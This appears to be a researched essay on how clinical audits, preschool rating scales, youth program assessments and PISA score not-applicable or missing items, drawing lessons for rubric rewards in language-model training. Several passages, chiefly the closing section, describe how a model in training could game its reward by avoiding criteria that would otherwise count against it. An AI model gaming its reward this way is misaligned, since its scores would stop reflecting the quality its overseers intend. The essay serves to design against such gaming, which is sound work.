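US quality measures usually report the percentage of eligible patients who received some recommended care. A patient can leave the denominator in two ways.

An exclusion removes patients from a measure before anyone checks whether they received the care. For example, a measure of mammography screening excludes women who have had both breasts removed, according to *Define the Denominator Exclusions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

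According to eCQI Resource Center's *Denominator exception*, an exception removes a patient from the denominator only if the patient did not receive the care and there was a valid reason, which may concern the patient's medical condition, the patient's wishes or the health system. In *CMS 69 denominator exception issue*, ONC, the federal health technology office, explains that the calculation first checks whether the patient received the care and looks for a valid reason only if the patient did not.

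In a measure of HIV screening, for example, a patient's death is an exception. ONC's *Confirmation of "Denominator Exception" Definition* explains that this allows a patient who was tested and died later in the year to still count as a success. If death were an exclusion, the clinic would lose credit for a test it performed.

Suppose $m$ patients received the care and $f$ did not, and $e$ of those $f$ had a valid reason. With exceptions, the score is

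$$\frac{m}{m + f - e} \;\geq\; \frac{m}{m+f}$$

An exception removes only failures, so it can raise the score but never lower it. An exclusion can also remove successes, so it can raise or lower the score. In the next table, a clinic has 100 patients, 20 of whom have a valid reason not to receive the care. Of the other 80, 60 received it.

| How many of the 20 received the care anyway | No adjustment | Exclusion | Exception |
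|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/100 = 60% | 60/80 = 75% | 60/80 = 75% |
| 5 | 65/100 = 65% | 60/80 = 75% | 65/85 = 76% |
| 20 | 80/100 = 80% | 60/80 = 75% | 80/100 = 80% |

If a criterion is truly N/A, a response cannot meet it, so exclusions and exceptions give the same score. They differ for a criterion that a good response may reasonably ignore. An exception would make that criterion optional, with credit for meeting it and no penalty for omitting it. The designer would need to excuse only omissions, because if the exception also excused failed attempts, a model could recommend a medicine with the wrong dose without penalty.

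CMS tries to limit both kinds of adjustment. Developers should support an exclusion with evidence, for example that it is common enough to distort the results, and they may not exclude patients because of systematically missing data. Exceptions for a patient's preference may need extra review. In *Testing of Denominator and Numerator Exclusions and Denominator Exceptions*, CMS tells developers to consider whether the provider can influence that preference. The same concern arises with response-level applicability. Developers should also calculate the measure with and without the preference exception and report how many patients it removed.

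### What happened when exceptions affected pay

In 2004 the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors partly by results, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, put the potential gain for an average practice at about £130,000 a year in 2005/06. Roughly half of the available money depended on clinical indicators, which the scheme calculated as

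$$\text{achievement} = \frac{N}{P - E}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients who met the indicator, $P$ is the number with the condition and $E$ is the number the practice reported as exceptions.

One indicator, for controlling blood pressure in patients with coronary heart disease, was worth up to 19 points. Practices earned no points at 25% achievement or below and all 19 at 70%, with points rising linearly in between. A practice that had controlled the blood pressure of 60 out of 100 such patients would earn 14.8 points if it reported no exceptions. It could earn all 19 by controlling the blood pressure of ten more patients, or by reporting 15 of the other 40 as exceptions, since 60/85 is 70.6%.

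More generally, if $m$ of $n$ patients meet the indicator, removing one failure raises the score $m/(n-1)$ times as much as turning that failure into a success. For this practice the ratio is 0.61. For a practice with nine successes out of ten, it is 1, so excusing the last patient raises the score as much as treating that patient. The same holds for a rubric under the drop rule: the higher a response already scores, the closer the gain from avoiding a criterion comes to the gain from meeting it.

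Allowing exceptions made clinical sense. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* mentions patients who are terminally ill, already take the highest dose they can tolerate, or have ignored three invitations to attend. Without exceptions, doctors would lose money over things they could not control, and some might give patients treatment they would be better off without.

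Healthcare Economist's *Pay for performance programs in the United Kingdom* (2009) quotes a study by Tim Doran and colleagues of the pay-for-performance scheme's first year in England. The median practice reported 6% of patients as exceptions. The exception rate was the strongest predictor of achievement, which rose by 0.31% for each 1% increase in exceptions. A few practices appeared to have reached high scores by excluding many patients.

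That correlation is weak evidence of gaming (removing patients to increase pay), because legitimate exceptions would also produce a correlation. If 80 of a practice's 100 patients meet an indicator, removing one legitimate exception from the other 20 raises achievement from 80% to 80.8%.

Doran, Fullwood and colleagues later studied these exclusions in *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (2008). They found that gaming was rare and that allowing exclusions benefited the scheme, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008). *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* covered 37 indicators at 8,229 English practices in 2008–09. The median rate was 2.7% for all exceptions and 0.44% for exceptions made because the patient had declined the care.

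Gravelle and colleagues used the upper threshold to test for gaming. Only practices below the threshold gained from more exceptions. The payment per point rose by 75% in the second year, which strengthened the incentive for those practices alone. The researchers compared practices above and below the threshold across 916 Scottish practices, adjusting for differences such as deprivation and ethnicity.

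Practices below the threshold in the first year reported 8.55% of patients as exceptions in the second. Their estimated rate without the incentive was 7.25%, which would make about 15% of their exceptions suspect. The paper's abstract puts the suspect share at 10.9%. Either figure could be too high if these practices had more patients who were unsuitable for reasons the data did not capture. Under either estimate, most exceptions appear legitimate, which is compatible with the finding that gaming was rare.

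Besides reporting exceptions, practices could change the denominator by influencing how many patients they recorded as having a condition. Another part of the payment formula rewarded practices above the upper threshold for a higher count, and they reported about 3.5% more disease than they would have below it. In the journal version, Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) concluded that practices had responded to ratio targets by changing denominators as well as numerators.

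Most doctors still did more than the scheme paid for. In the Scottish data, 90.8% of practices reported achievement above the upper thresholds, and they could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income. Their concern for patients probably limited the gaming. A reward designer shouldn't assume that a model trained to maximize its score will limit its gaming in the same way.

Exceptions and thresholds also combined to lower the standard. If a practice needs 70% achievement for full pay and reports 10% of its patients as exceptions, it has to succeed with only 63% of all its patients. *Mind the gap* (2008) accepts the clinical reasons for exceptions but argues that, once unsuitable patients are excluded, the upper threshold should be 100%.

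*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that older, poorer and sicker patients were slightly more likely to be excluded, and that excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. This could happen if doctors were correctly sparing very ill patients from unsuitable treatment or if they were neglecting patients who were hard to treat, and the death rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

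### The current British rules

The QOF now uses the term "personalised care adjustments" for exceptions. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) distinguishes them from exclusions, which the software applies automatically when a patient falls outside an indicator's definition. A patient who receives the care counts as a success even if the record contains an adjustment, so an adjustment works like a US exception.

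A practice can use an adjustment if the care is clinically unsuitable or the patient has declined it after a discussion. It can also use one for a patient who has not responded to at least two personal invitations sent at least seven days apart, or to three for cervical screening. A notice in the waiting room does not count as an invitation. Other adjustments cover patients who joined the practice or received their diagnosis late in the year and, for three indicators, cases where a service is unavailable.

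NHS England prohibits blanket adjustments. A practice cannot remove every patient who is under a hospital specialist, for instance, but must consider each one individually. It must record the reason in a form that an auditor can check, and it must renew many adjustments every year. Each removal therefore takes some effort, and the record shows whether a patient was unsuitable, refused or never replied, which a bare N/A label would not.

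NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026) reports adjustment rates ranging from 1.8% for the smoking indicators to 28.5% for those on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. A single limit for all indicators would therefore be too strict for some and have no effect on others. A single limit on N/A verdicts in a rubric would have the same problem.

The rates also depend on counting exclusions and adjustments separately. NHS England's *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of a practice with 100 heart disease patients, of whom 90 fall outside one indicator's definition and two have adjustments, leaving eight in the denominator. The practice has adjusted two of the ten patients to whom the indicator could apply, or 20%. But the payment system doesn't distinguish between the two groups and would show 92 adjusted patients, which looks like extreme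 gaming.

Under NHS England's rules, a practice cannot earn an indicator's points if it has no patients in the group the indicator covers. The QOF therefore applies the drop rule to patients within an indicator and the zero rule to an indicator with no patients. A zero is reasonable for a payment, because the practice had no work to do, but it would be a poor measure of quality. SSNAP instead leaves out any indicator for which a team has no score.

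### Combining indicators when patients qualify for different ones

An audit with several indicators needs one more rule, because patients differ in how many of them apply. Four common methods all use only the care that each patient needed:

- Pooled opportunities: add up all the care that patients received and divide by all the care they needed.
- Average of indicators: calculate the success rate for each indicator, then average the rates.
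- Average of patients: calculate the share of needed care that each patient received, then average the shares.
- All-or-none: report the percentage of patients who received everything they needed.

Suppose two hospitals each have ten patients. At each, eight patients need only aspirin, and two need aspirin, a statin, blood pressure treatment and advice on smoking. North Hospital gives aspirin to all ten and statins to the two who need them, but no blood pressure treatment or smoking advice. South Hospital gives all four kinds of care to the two patients who need them, but gives aspirin to only five of the other eight.

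| Method | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled opportunities | 12/16 = 75% | **13/16 = 81%** |
| Average of indicators | 50% | **93%** |
| Average of patients | **90%** | 70% |
| All-or-none | **80%** | 70% |

The average of indicators gives the blood pressure and smoking indicators half the total weight, although each applies to only two patients, so North scores 50%. The average of patients gives those two patients a fifth of the weight, and North scores 90%.

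All-or-none scoring favors hospitals whose patients need little care, for the same reason that a response with few applicable criteria is more likely to get a perfect drop score.

A benchmark that calculates a drop score for each response and averages the scores over prompts works like an audit that averages patients' scores. Pooling the criteria across prompts would give more weight to prompts with many applicable criteria, whose scores are also less noisy. Two benchmarks that both drop N/A criteria can still rank models differently, because the drop rule doesn't specify whether to average or pool.

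Reeves, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *Combining Multiple Indicators of Clinical Quality*, applied these four methods and a fifth, which counted patients who received at least 70% of the care they needed, to records from UK family practices. One data set covered 23 conditions and 1,178 patients at 16 practices. Six of those practices moved between the top and bottom quarters of the ranking depending on the method. The methods agreed more closely on the other data set, which covered three conditions and 3,285 patients at 60 practices.

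The number of patients per practice does not explain the difference, since it was about 74 in the first data set and about 55 in the second. But with 23 conditions, patients qualify for very different indicators, so some indicators probably depended on only a few patients in each practice.

Rankings changed much less in *Comparison of composite measure methodologies for rewarding quality of care*, a US study of 194,245 heart attack patients at 334 hospitals. The median hospital scored 95.5 with pooled opportunities and 88.9 with all-or-none scoring, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Both scores had similar correlations with 30-day death rates (−0.25 and −0.24), so death rates gave no reason to prefer either method.

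The method can matter even when an audit covers only one condition. *Composite measures of quality of health care*, a review of how researchers build such scores, describes a study by Simms and colleagues that also looked only at heart attack care and found that the method substantially affected hospital rankings. That study tried different weights as well as all-or-none scoring, which may explain some of the disagreement.

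All four methods also depend on which patients count as needing the care. *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, a study of UK heart attack records, left out patients with missing data and classified patients as ineligible if a treatment was not applicable or if they had declined it. A hospital that readily records refusals would therefore score higher than one that persuades half of its reluctant patients to accept treatment and records the rest as untreated.

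## How educational assessments score items that do not apply

In clinical audits, the staff being assessed often help decide which patients to exclude from the denominator. Observers who rate preschools with the Early Childhood Environment Rating Scale (ECERS) have less freedom. They watch a classroom for three hours and can mark an item N/A only where the scale's developers have allowed it. Zeng (2017), in *Comparing Validity Evidence of Two ECERS-R Scoring Systems*, reports that over 30 US states had adopted the revised edition, ECERS-R, in their preschool rating systems, many of which reward higher ratings with money.

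### From yes or no to a score out of seven

The third edition, ECERS-3, has 35 items, such as meals or art, in six subscales. Each item has about a dozen yes-or-no indicators, grouped at levels 1 (inadequate), 3 (minimal), 5 (good) and 7 (excellent). Level-1 indicators describe faults, so the better answer is "no" at that level and "yes" at the others.

The item score depends on how far up the levels a classroom gets:

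- Any fault at level 1 gives the item a score of 1.
- If there are no faults, meeting at least half of the level-3 indicators gives a 2, and meeting all of them gives a 3. Meeting fewer than half leaves the score at 1.
- A classroom that meets all of level 3 gets a 4 for at least half of level 5 and a 5 for all of it. Scores of 6 and 7 work the same way at level 7.

This is called stop scoring, because an unmet requirement at one level prevents credit at the next. ECERS applies the drop rule twice. The observer leaves N/A indicators out of the item score, then leaves N/A items out of the subscale and total averages.

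Under the rules in Clayton Early Learning's *ECERS-3 Updated 2022* (2022), a program that runs for less than two and a half hours and serves no food gets N/A for the whole meals item. If it serves anything, the observer must score the item, but three nutrition indicators (1.1, 3.2 and 5.2) become N/A when there is only one food component. The US meal guidelines that observers use require two components for a snack.

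Suppose a two-hour class serves only apple slices. The observer finds no other faults, and the class meets both remaining level-3 indicators and two of the four remaining level-5 indicators.

| Treatment of the three nutrition indicators | Faults | Level 3 | Level 5 | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as ECERS requires | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 4 |
| Counted as passes | 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 |
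| Fault excused, other two counted as unmet | 0 | 2 of 3 | No credit | 2 |
| All three counted as failures | 1 | No credit | No credit | 1 |

The drop and pass rules agree here, and they differ by at most one point on an item if at least one indicator applies at each level. They always agree on whether "all indicators met" holds, because neither counts an N/A indicator as unmet. They can differ only on "at least half". If a level has four indicators, one N/A and one met, the drop rule gives 1/3, which is less than half, while the pass rule gives 2/4, which is exactly half.

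The zero rule distorts scores much more, because a single N/A indicator at level 3 would limit the item to a score of 2, however well the class did at levels 5 and 7. Hard gating caused a similar problem in the GEAR experiments.

ECERS's developers also describe an alternative in which observers score every indicator, regardless of the results at lower levels. Zeng cites preliminary research in which 25% of childcare centers would have moved above one state's cutoff for more funding under this method. FPG Child Development Institute's *Development of the ECERS-3™* now recommends marking every indicator to give a fuller picture of quality, although the item scores still follow the levels. A rubric designer could similarly store every verdict, including any that don't affect the reward.

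### How one missing item changes the total

Harms, Clifford and Cryer's *Scoresheet, Early Childhood Environment Rating Scale–Third Edition* divides each subscale's total by the "Number of Items scored". ERSI's *ECERS-3 101 Chapter 1 Learner Notes*, a training packet for observers, includes an exercise with scores for 34 items and an N/A for the technology item. The 34 scores total 151, so the class averages 151/34 = 4.44. The next table compares that average with the averages the class would get if the technology item received the lowest or highest possible score.

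| Technology item | Learning activities subscale | Total average |
|---|---|---|
| N/A, left out | 35/10 = 3.50 | 151/34 = 4.44 |
| Scored 1 | 36/11 = 3.27 | 152/35 = 4.34 |
| Scored 7 | 42/11 = 3.82 | 158/35 = 4.51 |

With this many items, one N/A hardly changes the total, though it changes the subscale score about three times as much. The total depends more on whether items or subscales are averaged. *Quality of early childhood education and care in Japanese accredited nursery centers*, a study that used ECERS-3, averaged the six subscale scores. For the class in the exercise, this raises the total from 4.44 to 4.61, because the four items on personal care, where the class did best, together count as much as the ten on learning activities.

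### Why the observer cannot choose

The score sheet offers an N/A option for only three of the 35 items, and for a limited number of indicators within the others. One reason to restrict it is that a missing activity is often a problem the observer needs to record. If nobody reads to the children all morning, for example, an observer could mark reading as N/A instead of recording its absence as a problem.

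Discretion would also make it easy to raise scores. In the training exercise, the class scored 2 on both art and understanding written numbers. An observer who marked both items N/A out of sympathy would raise the class's average from 4.44 to 147/32 = 4.59. Two observers could also give different scores for the same morning because one was more forgiving. If a fixed list sets out when N/A is allowed, observers can still disagree about what happened, but they have less room to disagree about whether it should count.

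The rules for scoring an absent event differ by indicator. Most of these examples come from the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Additional Notes for Clarification for the ECERS-3* (2021), and the first comes from Clayton Early Learning's notes.

| What the observer sees | What the observer does | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| A child briefly uses a screen, and this is rare | Marks the technology item N/A | Drop |
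| Children use a private space without any problems | Marks "yes" for the indicator about problems there | Pass |
| Children get less than an hour of free play | Gives no credit for a level-5 indicator on peer interaction | Zero |
| No child's behavior has a negative effect that staff could explain | Requires a second explanation of a positive effect | None of the four |

The last row covers the discipline item, which normally requires staff to explain one negative and one positive effect of children's actions. On a peaceful morning there is no negative effect to explain, so staff must explain two positive ones. Replacing the requirement keeps the amount of evidence the same, which none of the four simple rules does. A rubric could also do this. For example, an answer that recommends no medicine could earn the dose criterion's points by giving equally specific advice about rest or fluids.

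The meals item can get different marks when there is no meal to observe. A two-hour program without food gets N/A. But according to Clayton Early Learning (2025), if an observer sees no mealtime during a three-hour visit, indicator 1.1 is marked "yes", which is a fault, so the item scores 1. Applicability here is prompt-level because it depends on the program's length, which is known before the visit and which staff can't change that morning to avoid the item.

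The technology item is closer to response-level applicability, because teachers can avoid it by not using screens. Under the break-even rule, a class that averages 4.44 raises its total by using technology only if it scores at least 5 on the item. That incentive seems acceptable here because, according to Wisconsin's notes, many children already get a lot of screen time at home and more at preschool is not in their interest. The same rule would be a poor one for reading, because avoiding reading would harm the children.

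Written conditions also have to cover borderline cases. In ITERS-3, the version for infants and toddlers, some items are N/A when all the children are under a certain age. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families allows one exception: the item can still be N/A if only one child is over the limit, and by less than a month. Otherwise, the observer must score the item. The one-month limit is arbitrary, but every observer can apply it the same way.

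Fixed permissions can be unfair to unusual programs. Zeng interviewed 13 coaches who help preschools improve their ratings, and they were frustrated by indicators that some programs could not realistically meet because of their facilities, culture or teaching philosophy. Developers can give each observer more freedom or revise the scale. When they wrote ECERS-3, they removed the item on greeting and departing because observers usually could not see it, according to ERSI. They also removed the item on children with disabilities, many of whose indicators were not observable, and spread its concerns across the other items.

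### Separate codes for absent and inapplicable

An observation tool for youth programs, the Program Quality Assessment, separates these cases more explicitly. Assessors rate staff practices 1, 3 or 5. Weikart Center's *Additional Scoring Guidance* (2020) adds two codes for items without a rating:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The practice should have occurred but did not, or was of low quality | Staff ran out of time for reflection |
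| X | The situation needed to score the item did not occur | No conflict arose, so staff had none to resolve |
| NS | The organization decided in advance not to score the item | An online program leaves out most items about the physical space |

Assessors may use X only for items that list it as an option. Under the guidance, they should not use it in place of a 1, even on a bad day or when the program's format makes the practice difficult. Suppose a scale has four items, rated 5, 3, 1 and X. Excluding the X, its average is 9/3 = 3. If the assessor changed the 1 to an X, the average would rise to 4.

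X and NS have the same effect on the average, but recording them separately lets a manager tell whether a program had no conflicts or the organization had decided beforehand not to examine how staff handle them. Many NS codes across a network would mean that its scores cover less of the tool, and many X codes on one item might mean that a single visit is too short to assess it.

However, X also covers items that apply but cannot be assessed, and these deserve their own code. For example, an assessor who arrives late and misses the start of a session marks the greeting X, although it may have taken place. Counting X codes would therefore give the wrong figure for how often situations arise.

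The tool also gives no scale score if fewer than half of the scale's items have ratings, no domain score if fewer than half of the domain's scales have scores, and no total if fewer than half of the domains have scores. Together, these limits still allow a total based on a small share of the items. If exactly half of the ratings or scores are present at each stage and the groups are of equal size, the total rests on 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the items. A rubric with nested categories would also need a minimum for the number of criteria scored overall.

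### "Not observed" on checklists for trainees

Teachers of medicine and nursing use similar checklists. In an exam where an actor plays the patient, every student faces the same case, so the examiners can write a checklist to fit it and N/A should be rare. Supervisors on a ward can't choose what happens, so the mini-CEX, a short form for rating a trainee during a real consultation, lets them mark a skill as not observed. A trainee who only takes a patient's history gets no rating for physical examination, and the supervisor can rate that skill with another patient.

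A less obvious problem with checklists for practical procedures is that doing one step well can make another unnecessary. Suppose a ten-step checklist for taking blood includes "If the first attempt fails, uses a new needle for the second". Two trainees do the other nine steps correctly, but one finds the vein on the first attempt, while the other misses, changes the needle and then succeeds.

| Trainee | Zero rule | Drop rule | Pass rule |
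|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at the first attempt | 9/10 = 90% | 9/9 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Misses, then uses a new needle | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |

The zero rule gives the better score to the trainee who missed the vein at the first attempt. Under the other two rules the two trainees tie, so the checklist needs a separate item for finding the vein at the first attempt if that matters. The zero rule could cause the same problem in a rubric for coding agents with a criterion such as "If the tests fail, the agent finds the cause before changing the code", because an agent whose code works the first time has no failure to investigate and would get a zero on that criterion.

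An assessment that allows "not observed" also needs a limit on how many items can be marked that way. Publishers of psychological questionnaires set such limits for skipped questions. MHS's *Appendix A* for Conners 4, a questionnaire about attention and behavior, sets a maximum number of omissions for each scale and describes scaling up the total when someone skips a question. A person who scores 10 on five of six questions gets 10 × 6/5 = 12, which is the drop rule expressed as a total.

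### Test questions that students did not reach

Educational researchers have studied a related problem in timed tests, where some students run out of time before the last questions. Unlike not-applicable criteria, these questions apply to every student, but the examiner faces the same choice of what to put in the numerator and denominator of the score. There are three main options.

One way to score unreached questions is to mark them wrong, which is the zero rule. Another is to ignore them, which is the drop rule. Suppose a test has 40 questions. Ana reaches 30 and gets 24 right, while Ben reaches all 40 and gets 28 right.

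| Treatment | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 24/40 = 60% | **28/40 = 70%** |
| Ignored | **24/30 = 80%** | 28/40 = 70% |

Marking Ana's ten unanswered questions at the end of the test wrong combines speed and accuracy in one score, though the test may be meant to measure only accuracy. Ignoring them assumes that she would have done as well on them as on the questions she answered. A statistical model can correct for how hard those ten questions are, but it can't distinguish from her answers alone whether she was slow and careful or had given up.

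The third option is to model the missing answers by using the number of unreached questions as evidence about ability. In a simple version, student $i$'s ability is

$$\theta_i = \alpha + \beta u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $u_i$ is the share of questions the student did not reach and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else about the student. The value of $\beta$ is estimated from all the students. If those who reach fewer questions also tend to do worse on the questions they answer, $\beta$ is negative and the model lowers Ana's estimate. If there is no such pattern, $\beta$ is near zero and the result is almost the same as ignoring the questions.

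For instance, suppose students who leave ten questions unreached typically have an ability equivalent to 65% correct. If the model gives that figure a weight of 0.2 and Ana's own answers a weight of 0.8, her estimate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 65 = 77%. This is reasonable for estimating a country's average but harder to justify in Ana's grade, where she loses three points because of how other slow students performed.

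### What PISA changed in 2015

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries and reports national averages. Before 2015, PISA ignored the questions a student had not reached when it estimated how hard those questions were, but marked them wrong when it estimated the student's ability.

In 2015 the OECD began treating unreached questions as not administered at both stages, which made the stages consistent and removed an advantage for students who guessed at the end. If Ana had filled in her last ten answers at random on a test with four options per question, she would have got 2.5 more right on average. Guessing would raise her expected score from 60% to 66% if unreached questions counted as wrong, but lower it from 80% to 66% if they were ignored. The old rule would therefore have favored countries where students learn to fill in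 every blank, even if those students knew no more than others.

PISA still included the number of unreached questions in its statistical model as indirect evidence about students' ability, as in the third option.

The OECD warned that the new treatment might give higher scores to countries whose students left many questions unanswered. If students get a share $p$ of the questions they reach right and leave a share $u$ of all questions unreached, ignoring the unreached questions instead of counting them as wrong raises the share correct by $p \times u$. These two invented countries show how that could change a ranking.

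| Country | Correct among those reached | Unreached | Marked wrong | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 65% | 6% | 61.1% | **65.0%** |
| South | 63% | 1% | **62.4%** | 63.0% |

A difference of a few percentage points in unreached questions is enough to reverse the order of countries with close scores, but it would not move a country from the bottom of the table to the top. Comparing countries' actual scores from 2012 and 2015 would not isolate the effect, because in 2015 the OECD also changed other parts of its scoring model and most countries moved from paper to computers.

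The main objection to ignoring unreached questions is that it rewards students for answering fewer questions. A student who expects to do badly on the later questions can work slowly on the early ones and then stop. Including the number of unreached questions in the model weakens that incentive, but it only adjusts for the average pattern, so a strong student who stops early on purpose could still gain. This may not matter much for PISA, since students never receive their own scores and have little reason to plan around the rule, but it would matter more in a school-leaving examination.

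### From one test to thousands of attempts

Two practices from these assessments transfer easily to rubric rewards. Designers can decide in advance which criteria may be N/A and write the condition next to each one, as ECERS's developers did. The judge then gets an N/A option only for those criteria. Designers can also give the judge separate codes for "failed", "not applicable" and "cannot be assessed", which would avoid the problem with the late assessor.

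The evidence about how people respond to scoring rules is less useful. A student takes PISA once and never sees a score, so has no chance to find out that stopping early raises it. A model in training gets a reward for every response, and RuACT's published counts imply that its 200 training steps involved roughly 100,000 scored responses. Even if leaving out a topic raises the reward only slightly, training can reinforce the omission thousands of times, and the model doesn't need to understand the rule or intend to exploit it.

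Preschools are a closer comparison than students because they know the scale, work with coaches to improve their scores and may receive money for a higher rating. But a preschool gets a new rating only occasionally, and its staff have reasons besides the rating to care about the children.

Repeated attempts also undermine the modeling approach. A designer could estimate $\beta$ from a model's responses before training and use it to adjust the reward for the number of N/A criteria. That estimate would describe how the model behaved before it was rewarded for avoiding criteria. Once training rewards avoidance, a high number of N/A criteria may start to indicate avoidance instead of concise writing, and the adjustment would be too small. The designer would have to re-estimate $\beta$ during training, which would change the reward while the model was still learning from it.
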